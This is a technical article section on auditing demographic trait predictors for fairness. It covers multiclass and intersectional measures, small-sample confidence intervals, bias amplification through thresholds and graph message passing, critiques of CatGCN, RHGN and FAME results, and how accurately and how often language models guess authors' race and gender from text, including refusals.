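Beattie and colleagues made this comparison in podcast data by counting women labelled as men and men labelled as women. The result depends heavily on the score threshold for the label "woman". Raising it lowers recall for women and raises recall for men, so a gap may come from the threshold rather than from the embedding. An auditor therefore has to use the same threshold as the service.

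Equal recall doesn't make the labels equally reliable. On a games forum with 100 women and 900 men, a predictor with 80% recall for both groups would label 80 women and 180 men as women. Only 31% of the people labelled "woman" would be women, while 97% of those labelled "man" would be men. People whose gender is neither of the two classes always receive a wrong label, and the comparison leaves them out unless the test data include their actual gender.

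### Traits with more than two values

Age usually comes in five or more bands, and income or occupation in several classes. The standard fairness formulas are written for two groups and two labels, so researchers often merge categories before measuring fairness. Merging can change whether a predictor is judged fair.

In a small example from Purificato's dissertation, RHGN again predicts the gender of Alibaba shoppers. The dataset groups shoppers into seven age bands, whose limits are not published. The table shows how often the model assigned the positive gender label in each band.

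| | Band 0 | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 | Band 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share given the positive label | 81% | 91% | 91% | 92% | 89% | 72% | 78% |
| Share of all users | 21.7% | 1.6% | 17.6% | 23.7% | 30.8% | 4.5% | 0.01% |

In the dissertation, merging bands 0 to 3 into one group and bands 4 to 6 into another gives rates of 88.7% and 79.7%. Band 4 has a higher rate than band 0, but merging puts it in the group with the lower rate and band 0 in the group with the higher rate. Purificato concludes that merging can make a disadvantaged group look advantaged.

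That conclusion holds, but the nine-point gap between the merged groups probably doesn't. Both merged figures match simple averages of the bands' rates, which give band 6, with about 17 people, the same weight as band 4, with more than 50,000. Weighting each band by its share of users gives 88.0% and 86.8%, a gap of about one point.

Purificato, Boratto and De Luca (2024), in *Toward a Responsible Fairness Analysis*, extended four measures so that nobody has to merge anything. The multigroup versions keep two labels but compare any number of groups. The multiclass versions also allow any number of labels. For each class m and group n, they compute:

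- statistical parity: P(Ŷ = m | S = n)
- equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = m | Y = m, S = n)
- treatment equality: P(Ŷ = m | Y ≠ m, S = n) / P(Ŷ ≠ m | Y = m, S = n)
- overall accuracy equality: the sum over all classes m of P(Ŷ = m | Y = m, S = n)

In the dissertation, each value must be the same "for each class and group". The sensible reading is that the value for a given class should be the same in every group, because the literal reading would require a predictor to assign each of three spending classes to a third of users, whatever they spend.

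Purificato applied the extensions to both networks on four datasets. The networks predicted the spending class of Alibaba and JD shoppers, the field of work of 13,504 users of the Slovak social network Pokec, and the salary class of 403 NBA basketball players. Every comparison was between age groups. When Purificato merged the ages into two groups and the classes into two, 15 of the 32 combinations of dataset, network and measure showed no significant difference. When the age bands were separated again, at least one band stood out in 14 of those 15. On JD, for example, CatGCN assigned the upper spending class about equally often to the two merged age groups, but the rates for the five original bands ranged from 71% to 78%.

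Merging classes can hide a model's failure to recognise one of them in any group. Alibaba's three spending classes are low, middle and high, and only 7% of users are in the high class. With middle and high merged, RHGN's recall for the combined class was between 84% and 94% in every age band. With the classes separate, its recall for high spenders was between 1% and 3%, so the high combined recall came from recognising middle spenders. The result for high spenders would still nearly satisfy equal opportunity, since recall differs by less than two percentage points between age bands. Fairness results therefore need to include the rates themselves as well as the gaps between groups.

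Purificato left out results for the multiclass version of overall accuracy equality, saying they would repeat the two-class results. This is inconsistent with the published recalls. For the first age band on JD, CatGCN's recalls add up to 1.21 with two classes and 1.45 with four.

Recall also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error, so when a trait has more than two labels, two groups can have the same recall but receive different wrong labels. Suppose an age predictor correctly labels 70% of women and 70% of men aged 18 to 24, but puts the remaining women in the band 25 to 34 and the remaining men in the band under 18. The multiclass equal opportunity value is 70% for both groups, but on a service that restricts minors, only the mislabelled men would lose access. This would violate Hardt and colleagues' original definition of equalised odds, which requires the prediction to be independent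 of the group among people with the same true trait. The definition applies to traits with any number of values, so every kind of mistake must be equally common in each group.

### Intersecting groups and small samples

A predictor can perform equally well for women and men, and for younger and older people, but worse for some combinations of gender and age. For example, if recall is 80% for younger women and older men but 60% for younger men and older women, and the four groups are the same size, recall is 70% for each gender and each age group. The difference appears only when recall is measured separately for each combination of gender and age.

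Two genders, seven age bands and five ethnic groups make 70 combinations, many with few members. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found that some combinations of race and gender in a widely used census dataset of 48,842 people had fewer than 50 members, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band had only one.

Any gap measured on a sample is partly due to chance. If two groups have measured true positive rates p₁ and p₂, based on n₁ and n₂ people, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

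p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Only people who have the trait count towards n, so the 600 women in the shopper table contribute 180. The difference in recall is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, and its standard error is √(0.16/180 + 0.24/180) = 0.047. The interval runs from 10.8 to 29.2 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the sample had only 20 women and 20 men in the age band, and the predictor found 16 of the women and 12 of the men, the difference would be the same but the interval would run from −7.7 to 47.7 points. This result is compatible with no gap and with a very large one, so it doesn't show that the predictor is fair.

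The formula itself is unreliable for small counts. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of statistical parity that uses an interval of this type only if at least 30 people in the group, and at least 30 outside it, have received each label. Otherwise, the test starts by assuming that all combinations of rates are equally plausible, updates this with the observed counts, draws many pairs of rates from the resulting distribution, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, also switches methods for AUC in groups of 50 or fewer, where the usual intervals miss the true value too often.

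If a group is too small, no result can establish a gap. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when a predictor withholds a label from 90% of the population, a group must have at least 35 members for the test to find it at a disadvantage, even if none of them receive the label. This matches the probability that 35 randomly chosen people all go without the label, which is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%. The minimum group size is larger for rarer traits.

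Purificato's significance tests don't address this problem. They compare 40 repeated runs of each experiment, which shows how much the results vary from run to run but not how much they would vary with different people. The dissertation lists Alibaba's age band 6 as advantaged in two comparisons, although that band has about 17 members in the whole dataset and fewer in the test set. The differences between large age bands are more credible.

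Summaries over many groups exaggerate unfairness. Auditors often report the difference between the best and worst group. Suppose a predictor has a true recall of 80% in each of 100 groups, and the sample contains 50 people with the trait from each. Chance alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of √(0.16/50), or 5.7 percentage points, and the highest and lowest of 100 such rates will typically be about 28 points apart. Lum and colleagues tested six common summaries in simulations, and all of them overstated the true differences. They recommend using the variance of the group rates, because its error is easy to subtract:

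corrected variance = observed variance − average of pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ

where k runs over the groups. Analysts often estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recalculating a result on many random resamples of the data. Resampling adds chance variation a second time, so Lum and colleagues subtract nearly twice as much from each resampled result. In simulations with 100 equally sized groups and no true differences, ordinary 95% intervals never contained the correct value of zero in 1,000 attempts, while the corrected ones contained it 99.7% of the time. They then examined a classifier that predicts from the census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals indicated that its true positive rate differed by age and by race. After correction, both intervals included zero.

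Excluding small groups would avoid the noise, but any unfairness to them would go unmeasured. Another approach multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population, but this also gives small groups little protection, since a gap of 40 points for 1% of users counts as only 0.4 points. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts only the part of a gap that lies beyond its confidence interval. That part is 10.8 points for the recall gap in the shopper table and zero in the sample with 20 women and 20 men. This prevents false alarms, but a small group that the predictor works poorly for also scores zero until someone collects more data, so an auditor should publish the interval as well.

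### Choosing a measure

When base rates differ across groups, a predictor generally can't satisfy all the measures, so an auditor has to decide which errors matter based on what happens to people after the prediction.

On a service that restricts minors, an adult wrongly labelled a minor loses access or has to prove their age, so an auditor needs to compare the false positive rate among adults in each group. A minor whom the predictor misses may see material meant for adults, so the auditor also needs to compare recall among minors. If a company shows advertisements to everyone with a certain label, checking predictive parity shows whether some groups receive more irrelevant ones. If a bank combines the score with other evidence, calibration matters more, because a score of 66% should mean the same thing for every customer.

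Researchers who use predictions to estimate how many people in a sample belong to an age band need false positives and false negatives to cancel out within each group, even if some individual labels are wrong. This happens when the ratio used in treatment equality, false positives to false negatives, is 1. In the shopper table it is 2.33 for women and 0.61 for men, so the estimate would be too high for women and too low for men.

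For traits that people have reason to hide, such as pregnancy, TP/N may be more informative than the usual measures. It is the share of the whole group that the predictor correctly exposes. If people wanted to hide being 25 to 34, the predictor would expose 24% of women and 27% of men, even though its recall is higher for women.

When both kinds of error matter, someone has to decide how much weight to give each one. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposes minimising the weighted total of errors while keeping the difference in false negative rates within a small tolerance, instead of demanding exact equality. If missing a person counts five times as much as a false label, the average weighted error in the shopper table is (5 × 36 + 84)/600 = 0.44 per woman and (5 × 72 + 44)/400 = 1.01 per man. If a false label counts five times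 as much as a miss, the averages are 0.76 and 0.73, so women fare slightly worse than men. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the predictor would fail under either weighting, because it misses 20% of the women in the age band and 40% of the men.

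## How predictors enlarge group differences

The shopper predictor in the earlier tables labelled 38% of women and 38% of men as "25 to 34", although 30% of the women and 45% of the men were in that age band, so its errors hid a real difference. Predictors can also exaggerate a difference, which researchers call bias amplification. For example, a predictor that gave the label to 20% of these women and 55% of these men would widen the gap from 15 percentage points to 35.

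A perfect predictor can fail statistical parity, but it does not amplify bias, because its labels match the truth in every group. As *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out, a model that gives a label to women and men at different rates amplifies bias only if those rates differ from those in its training data.

### Measuring amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the first widely used measure. They trained a model to recognise both the activity in a photograph and the gender of the person doing it. Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training pictures, but only 16% in the model's predictions for new pictures. For an activity o and a gender g, they define a bias score:

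b(o, g) = pictures showing o and g / pictures showing o and a person of any gender

Amplification for each activity is the majority gender's share of people in the predictions minus its share in the training data. It averaged 0.050 across 212 activities, and 0.072 across those in which one gender already made up at least 70% of the people in the training data. Only 46% of the activities showed an increase, so the average combines large increases with many cases of no change or a decrease.

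Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that this measure can have the wrong sign when one group is larger than the other. Zhao and colleagues had also used a collection with about 2.5 times as many pictures of men as of women. Ovens appeared in a larger share of the pictures of women than of men, but the measure treated ovens as linked to men because men appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens. The trained model strengthened the link between ovens and women, but the measure gave −0.10, which indicates a decrease in bias.

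The measure also combines two different errors. A model can assign a trait because of a person's group, or assign a group because of a person's trait. In the same collection, men made up 70% of the people pictured with keyboards, but 83% in the predictions. The model detected too few keyboards in pictures of men (0.20% of the pictures, when 0.32% contained one), so the error came from its gender predictions. It labelled the person as a man in 78% of the keyboard pictures. A gender predictor that works from purchases could also label too many keyboard buyers as men.

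Wang and Russakovsky therefore measure each direction separately. For a group a and a trait T, with T̂ as the predicted trait, they compute

Δ = P(T̂ = 1 | A = a) − P(T = 1 | A = a)

They keep the sign of Δ if the trait is more common in the group than in the whole population, reverse it if the trait is less common, and average over all groups and traits. Exchanging A and T gives the measure for predictions of the group. *DPA* (2024) keeps the two directions but uses a separate model to predict the trait from the group. It compares how accurately this model predicts the traits when they come from the original predictor and when they are the true ones.

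### How a threshold turns 60 points into 88

A predictor can amplify group differences even when it makes the best possible use of accurate information. Suppose that groups A and B are the same size, and that 80% of group A and 20% of group B have a trait. An embedding reveals each person's group and gives them a score x. In both groups, scores follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of +0.5 for people with the trait and −0.5 for people without it.

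The evidence from the score is the ratio of the two normal densities at x:

exp(−(x − 0.5)²/2) / exp(−(x + 0.5)²/2) = exp(x)

Without the score, the odds of having the trait are 4 (80 to 20) in group A and ¼ in group B. Multiplying these by exp(x) gives the odds for an individual with score x. The most accurate rule assigns the trait whenever the individual's odds exceed 1. In group A this means 4·exp(x) > 1, so the threshold is −ln 4, or −1.39. In group B it is +1.39. The remaining figures follow from the cumulative normal distribution Φ.

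| | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | given | 80% | 20% |
| Threshold t | −ln(odds before the score) | −1.39 | +1.39 |
| True positive rate | Φ(0.5 − t) | 97% | 19% |
| False positive rate | Φ(−0.5 − t) | 81% | 3% |
| Share who receive the label | base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate | 94% | 6% |
| Accuracy | base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate) | 81% | 81% |

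The predictor widens a true gap of 60 points between the groups to 88. Its accuracy is the same in both groups, but its errors fall mainly on people who are unusual for their group. It finds 97% of the people with the trait in group A but only 19% in group B, and it assigns the trait to 81% of the people in group A who lack it.

The individual score adds very little accuracy here. A rule that ignored it and gave the label to everyone in group A and nobody in group B would be 80% accurate. Amplification increases as evidence about the individual gets weaker. With the best thresholds for the new scores, halving the distance between the two means widens the gap to almost 100 points, while doubling the distance reduces it to 68. Wang and Russakovsky observed a similar effect when they covered the people in photographs, so that a model had to infer gender from the surrounding objects. Amplification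 in its gender predictions rose from 0.027 to 0.049.

The predictor needs information about the group to produce this result. Without it, the best threshold is zero for everyone, and the predictor assigns the label to 61% of group A and 39% of group B, which shrinks the gap to 23 points. The result also depends on converting scores into labels. The estimated probabilities average exactly 80% in group A and 20% in group B, so a service that kept them would preserve the true difference.

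The amplification in this example is 0.14 by both measures. If group B were nine times as large as group A, the directional measure would still be 0.14, but the older measure would be −0.32 because most people with the trait would then belong to group B.

Changing the threshold can remove nearly all amplification. In the photographs that Zhao and colleagues used, the model labelled 75.6% of people as men, while the true share was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold to match the true share, and amplification on the older measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate correction, which constrains the gender ratio for each object across the whole test set, reduced it only to 0.021.

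In the two-group example, thresholds of −0.60 for group A and +0.60 for group B give the label to exactly 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Amplification disappears, and accuracy falls from 81% to 78%. The true positive rates are still 86% and 46%, so the predictor remains far from equal opportunity. Wang and Russakovsky found a similar result for COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It showed little amplification at almost every threshold, but its false positive rates differed widely between two racial groups at all realistic thresholds.

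### Averaging over similar neighbours

A graph neural network can weaken the evidence about an individual before any threshold applies. Message passing helps prediction because neighbours are often alike. The 2024 survey *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* gives the example that people who buy similar products tend to be close in age. Averaging over such neighbours reduces the noise in each person's data, but it also removes real differences between them.

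In an invented graph of five users, each person starts with one number, and a positive number suggests that they are a parent. The layer replaces each person's number with the average of their own number and their neighbours' numbers.

| | Age | Parent | Neighbours | Start | After one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | Over 40 | Yes | Ivo, Jon | 3 | (3 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 1 |
| Ivo | Over 40 | Yes | Hana, Jon | 1 | (1 + 3 − 1) / 3 = 1 |
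| Jon | Over 40 | No | Hana, Ivo, Kim | −1 | (−1 + 3 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1 |
| Kim | Under 40 | Yes | Jon, Lea | 1 | (1 − 1 − 3) / 3 = −1 |
| Lea | Under 40 | No | Kim | −3 | (−3 + 1) / 2 = −1 |

The layer has moved every member of the two age groups to their group's original average, 1 or −1. With a threshold of zero, the original numbers give everyone the right label. After the layer, all three people over 40 are labelled "parents" and neither of the younger two is. The gap between the groups in the share labelled "parents" has grown from 17 points (two thirds against a half) to 100. Jon, who is over 40 and has no children, and Kim, who is a young parent, now have the wrong labels. In a second layer, the link between Jon and Kim reduces the distance between the group averages from 2 to 1.5 but doesn't change any label.

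These numbers were chosen to make the effect complete. Real networks learn how to weight their inputs and may preserve more of a user's own data, but theory supports the general mechanism. *FMP* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically and in experiments that combining neighbours' data accumulates bias from the pattern of links. *BeMap* (2023) proves that message passing amplifies bias when nodes have unequal numbers of neighbours from different demographic groups, and proposes sampling a more balanced set of neighbours before each step. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* reports that graph networks are less fair than ordinary neural networks, which don't combine data from neighbours.

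### Small groups

Training usually minimises the total error, so a pattern that affects few people has little influence on the model. Zhao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a classifier trained only for accuracy gives everyone the most common label. RHGN came close to this when it missed nearly all of Alibaba's high spenders. Text-based predictors have a similar problem with low recall for minority authors.

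A shortage of labelled examples also makes it harder to learn how a small group differs from a large one. Most training methods discount patterns that rest on few people, to avoid fitting chance. Suppose that group B in the threshold example has only 20 labelled members, and that this caution has the same effect as adding 100 imaginary members with group A's base rate. The model's estimate for group B is then

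(20 × 20% + 100 × 80%) / 120 = 70%

The threshold for group B drops from +1.39 to −0.85. The model assigns the trait to 69% of the group, although only 20% have it, and its accuracy for the group falls from 81% to 47%. With 2,000 labelled members, the estimate would be 23% and accuracy would barely change.

The gap in labels between the groups has shrunk from 88 points to 25, so the directional measure of amplification would be negative (−0.18). But the predictor has become much worse for group B, and an auditor who measured only amplification would miss this harm.

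The composition of the training data can affect amplification more than the choice of network does. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of network to predict from photographs of faces whether someone was young. The women in the data were more often young than the men. Amplification varied too much between repeated runs for them to rank the networks, but it changed clearly when they altered the ratio of typical examples, such as young women, to atypical ones, such as young men.

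### Feedback

A service's predictions also affect the data it uses to train its next model. Suppose a shop labels a man as a woman and shows him products that mostly women buy. He buys some of them because they are what he sees. His next embedding lies closer to those of women, and the wrong label appears more certain.

*Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) simulates how distortions in records can carry over into embeddings. It models a job platform with 8,000 users and 300 offers, on which women and men have the same true interests. With a set probability, the records omit a woman's interest in a managerial job or a man's interest in an administrative one. The platform computes embeddings from these records by SVD and trains its rankings on them, without using gender as an input. If the records omitted 30% of these interests, women would appear 30% less interested in management than men,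 and a probe could learn to predict gender from a difference that exists only in the records. The simulation imposes the omissions, so it doesn't test whether recommendations would produce them.

Simple arithmetic shows when a loop would make a gap grow. Suppose that women's and men's preferences for a product differ by 20 percentage points. Half of all purchases follow these preferences, and half follow what the shop displays. The shop's predictions exaggerate the gap in its latest data by half. Then

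next gap = ½ × 20 + ½ × 1.5 × current gap

The gap in the purchase data grows from 20 to 25, then to about 29, and eventually approaches 40. If the predictions only reproduced the current gap, the gap would stay at 20. In this model, feedback enlarges a difference only if something else, such as a threshold, already amplifies it.

Feedback also makes amplification harder to measure. Once the gap in the data has reached 40 points, the predicted gap is 60. That is 20 points larger than the gap in the data, but 40 points larger than the true difference in preferences. Wang and Russakovsky warn that measures of amplification assume the truth is known, but a shop in this position would have only records altered by its own earlier predictions.

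### CatGCN and RHGN on shopping data

In experiments first published in 2022, Purificato and colleagues tested the fairness of two graph neural networks designed for user profiling, CatGCN and RHGN. The models predicted the gender of 166,958 Alibaba shoppers and 38,322 JD shoppers from their clicks, and the researchers compared the results for two age groups. They split JD shoppers at age 35 and merged Alibaba's seven age bands into two. Purificato's dissertation gives the full results, averaged over ten runs.

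| | Alibaba, CatGCN | Alibaba, RHGN | JD, CatGCN | JD, RHGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.7% | 81.2% | 72.1% | 73.5% |
| AUC | 0.714 | 0.681 | 0.712 | 0.658 |
| Gap in statistical parity | 0.046 ± 0.019 | 0.018 ± 0.013 | 0.033 ± 0.013 | 0.009 ± 0.007 |
| Gap in equal opportunity | 0.147 ± 0.080 | 0.133 ± 0.086 | 0.050 ± 0.017 | 0.041 ± 0.017 |
| Gap in overall accuracy equality | 0.175 ± 0.109 | 0.148 ± 0.101 | 0.062 ± 0.020 | 0.054 ± 0.017 |
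| Gap in treatment equality | 0.068 ± 0.021 | 0.017 ± 0.013 | 0.150 ± 0.066 | 0.019 ± 0.015 |

Always predicting the more common gender would be correct for 74.7% of the Alibaba shoppers and 64.2% of the JD shoppers, so the accuracies are less impressive than they look. The fairness gaps are absolute differences between the age groups, so zero is ideal. Overall accuracy equality compares sums of rates and treatment equality compares ratios of rates, so their gaps can't be read as percentage points.

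RHGN had the smaller gap in all eight comparisons, and Purificato and colleagues conclude that it is the fairer network. If the ± figures are standard deviations across runs, as they usually are, the evidence is strong for statistical parity and treatment equality but weak for the other two measures. On Alibaba, for example, the networks' average gaps in equal opportunity differed by 0.014, while each network's gap varied by more than 0.08 from run to run.

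The researchers attribute RHGN's advantage to its ability to represent several kinds of interaction. They argue that CatGCN uses only the presence or absence of a link between a user and an item, and that it amplifies discrimination by modelling which users clicked on the same items. Their experiments didn't test this explanation. To make the two networks comparable, they gave RHGN only click data, so it couldn't benefit from combining clicks with purchases. They also didn't run CatGCN without its co-click component, which would have shown whether that component made its results less fair.

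Thresholds are another possible explanation. RHGN had higher accuracy on both datasets but lower AUC, so it was worse at ranking people by gender. It also had lower F1 scores, which fall when a network misses many cases of a rare label. RHGN would show this pattern if it predicted the common label more often. A network that gave everyone the same label would have no gap in statistical parity or equal opportunity, so part of RHGN's apparent fairness may come from distinguishing less between people. Comparing the networks at thresholds that produce the same share of each label would test this.

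RHGN's advantage also disappears with other target traits. In Purificato's later tests on spending class, field of work and salary, CatGCN showed no significant unfairness between two age groups in 8 of 16 comparisons, and RHGN showed none in 7. These counts are a crude measure, because unfairness is less likely to reach significance when a network's results vary more between runs. But they give no reason to expect RHGN to be fairer in general. The two networks also favoured opposite age groups in the gender experiment on Alibaba, so replacing one with the other would mostly change which group was harmed.

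The experiments also can't show how much of the unfairness comes from message passing, because they compare two graph networks with each other, not with a network that ignores neighbours. And they don't compare the predictions with the true share of each gender in each age group, so the gaps in statistical parity might reproduce, enlarge or reduce real differences.

### Correcting the messages

Purificato's 2025 dissertation also proposes a method called Fairness-Aware Messages (FAME), which changes how much neighbours influence each other during training. In a standard graph convolutional network (GCN), a user's new vector is a weighted sum of the user's own vector and the neighbours' vectors. FAME multiplies each term by a correction δ:

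h′ᵤ = W Σᵥ δᵤᵥ hᵥ / √(nᵤ nᵥ), with δᵤᵥ = 1 + b·Δs

Here hᵥ is the current vector of v, who is either the user u or one of u's neighbours, and nᵤ and nᵥ are the numbers of neighbours that u and v have. W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a learned parameter, and Δs is the difference between the group attributes of u and v. A second version, A-FAME, adds b·Δs to the scores that determine each neighbour's weight in a graph attention network (GAT).

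The correction is meant to reduce the influence of neighbours from the user's own group, but it changes only messages between groups, which in the five-person graph are those between Jon and Kim. For neighbours in the same group, Δs is zero and δ is 1, so their messages don't change. The correction reduces the relative influence of a user's own group only when b·Δs is positive, which the equations don't ensure.

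Purificato tested FAME on two sets of credit data and on Pokec-z, a graph of about 67,000 users of a Slovak social network. On average, it reduced the gap in statistical parity by 69.8% and the gap in equal opportunity by 73.9%. Only the Pokec-z task predicts a personal trait: it predicts users' field of work and measures gaps between regions. The credit tasks predict whether someone is a good customer or will default.

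| Pokec-z | AUC | Gap in statistical parity, points | Gap in equal opportunity, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GCN | 0.742 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GCN without region as an input | 0.761 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| GCN with FAME | 0.617 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Standard GAT | 0.828 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| GAT without region as an input | 0.761 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GAT with A-FAME | 0.751 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The standard networks already had gaps of less than one percentage point, so the large relative improvements correspond to small absolute ones. Leaving out the region achieved most of the reduction for the GCN and preserved far more accuracy. For the GAT, it did slightly better than A-FAME on all three figures. By contrast, leaving out gender changed little in the podcast embeddings studied by Beattie and colleagues. Region may have fewer strong proxies in Pokec-z, or the differences between regions may be small to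 begin with.

FAME also lowers accuracy more than Purificato acknowledges. The dissertation gives the largest fall in AUC as 9.3%, but its results include a fall of 17% for the GCN on Pokec-z and one of 11% on the larger credit dataset. The results are averages of five runs, and the dissertation doesn't report how much the runs varied. Wang and Russakovsky found the same omission in 25 of 48 fairness papers from leading machine-learning conferences.

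Fairer methods also tended to be less accurate on this graph in other recent tests. In *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* (2025), three standard graph networks were 68.5% to 70.5% accurate on Pokec-z, while four methods designed for fairness were 63.7% to 67.5% accurate. A fifth fairness method, EDITS, ran out of memory, as it did in Purificato's tests, even though the graph's 67,000 users would be few for a large platform.

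*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) used larger graphs of people from public databases such as Wikidata to predict attributes such as occupation, with gender or nationality as the group attribute. On several of these graphs, networks designed for fairness often gained accuracy by becoming less fair. The benchmark compares three rules for when to stop training, because the stopping point affects the final network's accuracy and fairness. Two methods can therefore appear to differ in fairness only because their developers chose different compromises between fairness and accuracy.

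## Errors in predicting traits from text and conversation

A language model can guess someone's age, gender or race from a few sentences they have written. Some services prompt models for such guesses, and a chatbot can also make them while answering an unrelated question. The odds that a writer belongs to group A rather than group B depend on the relative sizes of the groups and on how much more likely a member of A is to write the text than a member of B.

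Errors can come from weak evidence or from how a model weighs it. When the evidence is weak, a model can be right most of the time by naming the larger group, but it will miss most members of smaller ones. A model that overrates the evidence, for instance by treating formal writing as near-proof that someone is older, relies on a stereotype and mislabels people who don't fit it. For traits such as depression, the evidence may be strong in one group's writing and almost absent from another's, so even the best possible model would be less accurate for the second group.

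### Guessing the majority group

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on Twitter posts by 1,000 survey respondents. The respondents had reported nine of their own characteristics, including race, age and income, so the researchers knew the right answers. The models saw only the text of a post, which averaged 92 characters.

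Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the correct race for 79% of the posts it answered. Since 79% of the respondents were White, answering "White" every time would have been equally accurate. Recall for each group shows how often the model correctly identified members of that group, which overall accuracy does not.

| True group | Share of respondents | Claude's recall |
|---|---|---|
| White | 78.7% | 96% |
| Black | 8.6% | 17% |
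| Hispanic | 5.2% | 22% |
| Mixed, Asian and other | 7.5% | 0–3% |

The sample contained about nine White respondents for every Black one. A post would have to be more than nine times as typical of Black authors as of White authors for "Black" to be the more likely answer, and few short posts are. The same threshold effect produces bias amplification. Claude didn't see the sample's composition, so it may have assumed a similar mix or treated "White" as the default.

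Claude's recall outside the White group was slightly better than Pagan and colleagues suggest when they describe it as near chance. Claude gave only 4% of White authors' posts any other label, so it was at least four times as likely to answer "Black" when the author was Black as when the author was White. It extracted some information from the posts, but rarely enough to change its answer. It did somewhat better than always giving the most common answer on gender (69% against 54%) and ideology (35% against 31%), and no better on the other six characteristics.

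OpenAI's GPT-5 did much better when Yang, Yao and colleagues tested it in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025). They collected 263 profiles from X (formerly Twitter) and gave the model more of each profile at each step.

| Information in the prompt | Age band correct | Gender correct | Race correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username and display name | 35% | 94% | 69% |
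| Also the profile description | 44% | 94% | 72% |
| Also one post | 51% | 95% | 77% |
| Also three posts | 52% | 97% | 80% |
| Also the profile image | 58% | 98% | 85% |

Guessing the largest racial group every time can't explain these results, because that group made up only 34% of the sample. If Claude's recall for each group had been the same here as in the survey sample, its accuracy on race would have been about 42% instead of 79%. Accuracy figures from samples with different compositions are therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

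Most of the information about race and gender came from names, and Yang and colleagues never tested posts alone. The labeling also made the task easier. Annotators judged gender from pronouns, first names and selfies, and race mainly from selfies, and GPT-5 received some of the same evidence. They also excluded anyone whose profile was ambiguous, which removed the people most likely to receive a wrong label. The age results are more trustworthy because the labels came from posts about birthdays, which the researchers withheld from the model. The gain from images is uncertain because a different model, GPT-4o, handled that step.

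Other tests confirm that accuracy depends on how much evidence the input contains. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave models the names of American voters who had reported their own race. The best configuration using names alone was right up to 84.7% of the time on balanced samples. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine open-weight models on résumés with the names removed and the listed languages held constant, but with cultural cues of varying strength left in the prose. The models always identified the intended ethnic group from the strongest cues, but did so only 8.6% to 69.0% of the time from the faintest. Even with the faintest cues, they tended to name a group when they could have declined to answer.

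### Refusals

The other two models in the survey test, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused to guess for 76% to 99% of the posts, depending on the characteristic. Refusing protects people from unwanted inferences, but it makes a model hard to audit. Pagan and colleagues did not report accuracy where a model answered fewer than 20% of the posts, because the posts it answered might be unusually easy.

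Refusals also make recall ambiguous. Suppose a model guesses the gender of 100 women and 100 men, answers for 50 of the women and 90 of the men, and is right 80% of the time for both. Among the people it answered for, recall is 80% for each gender, which shows how well the model works when it answers. Among everyone, recall is 40% for women and 72% for men, which shows how many people it labels correctly. An auditor needs both measures, along with the share of each group that received an answer.

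Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured the effect of refusals on predictions from names. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the names of 17,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their race as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Haiku labelled 50.5% of them and was right for 89.3% of those, so it correctly labelled 45.1% of all voters. It explicitly refused to label 21% of the voters and answered "Unknown" for another 29%.

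A specialised name classifier, pyethnicity, labelled every voter and was right for 78.5% of them. Among the voters Haiku had labelled, pyethnicity was right for 90.0%. When the researchers kept only the highest-confidence half of its predictions, accuracy rose to 94.1%. Haiku's apparent advantage came from leaving out difficult names. Every change to the instructions that reduced refusals also made the answers less accurate.

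Refusals can distort comparisons between groups even if all the remaining labels are right. Haiku was disproportionately likely to leave older Black voters unlabeled, so the Black voters it did label were younger on average than Black voters in general. Its labels overstated the average age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years, when the true gap was 4.3 years. Filling in the missing labels with another tool removed the error caused by refusals but not the error caused by wrong labels.

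*Polarization by Default* (2026), an earlier audit by some of the same researchers as the survey test, used a stricter rule to guess the demographics of Twitter authors. Two small models labeled each author from their profile and posts, and the audit kept a label only if both models gave the same one. The models agreed 79% of the time on average. This rule reduces false labels, but it leaves some authors unlabeled, much as refusals do, and two models that share a stereotype can agree on a wrong label. The later survey data avoid both problems. They also avoid a circularity that Pagan and colleagues point out, in which the language patterns a model uses to guess an author's group may also affect how it ranks the author's posts.

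### Writers who don't fit the stereotype

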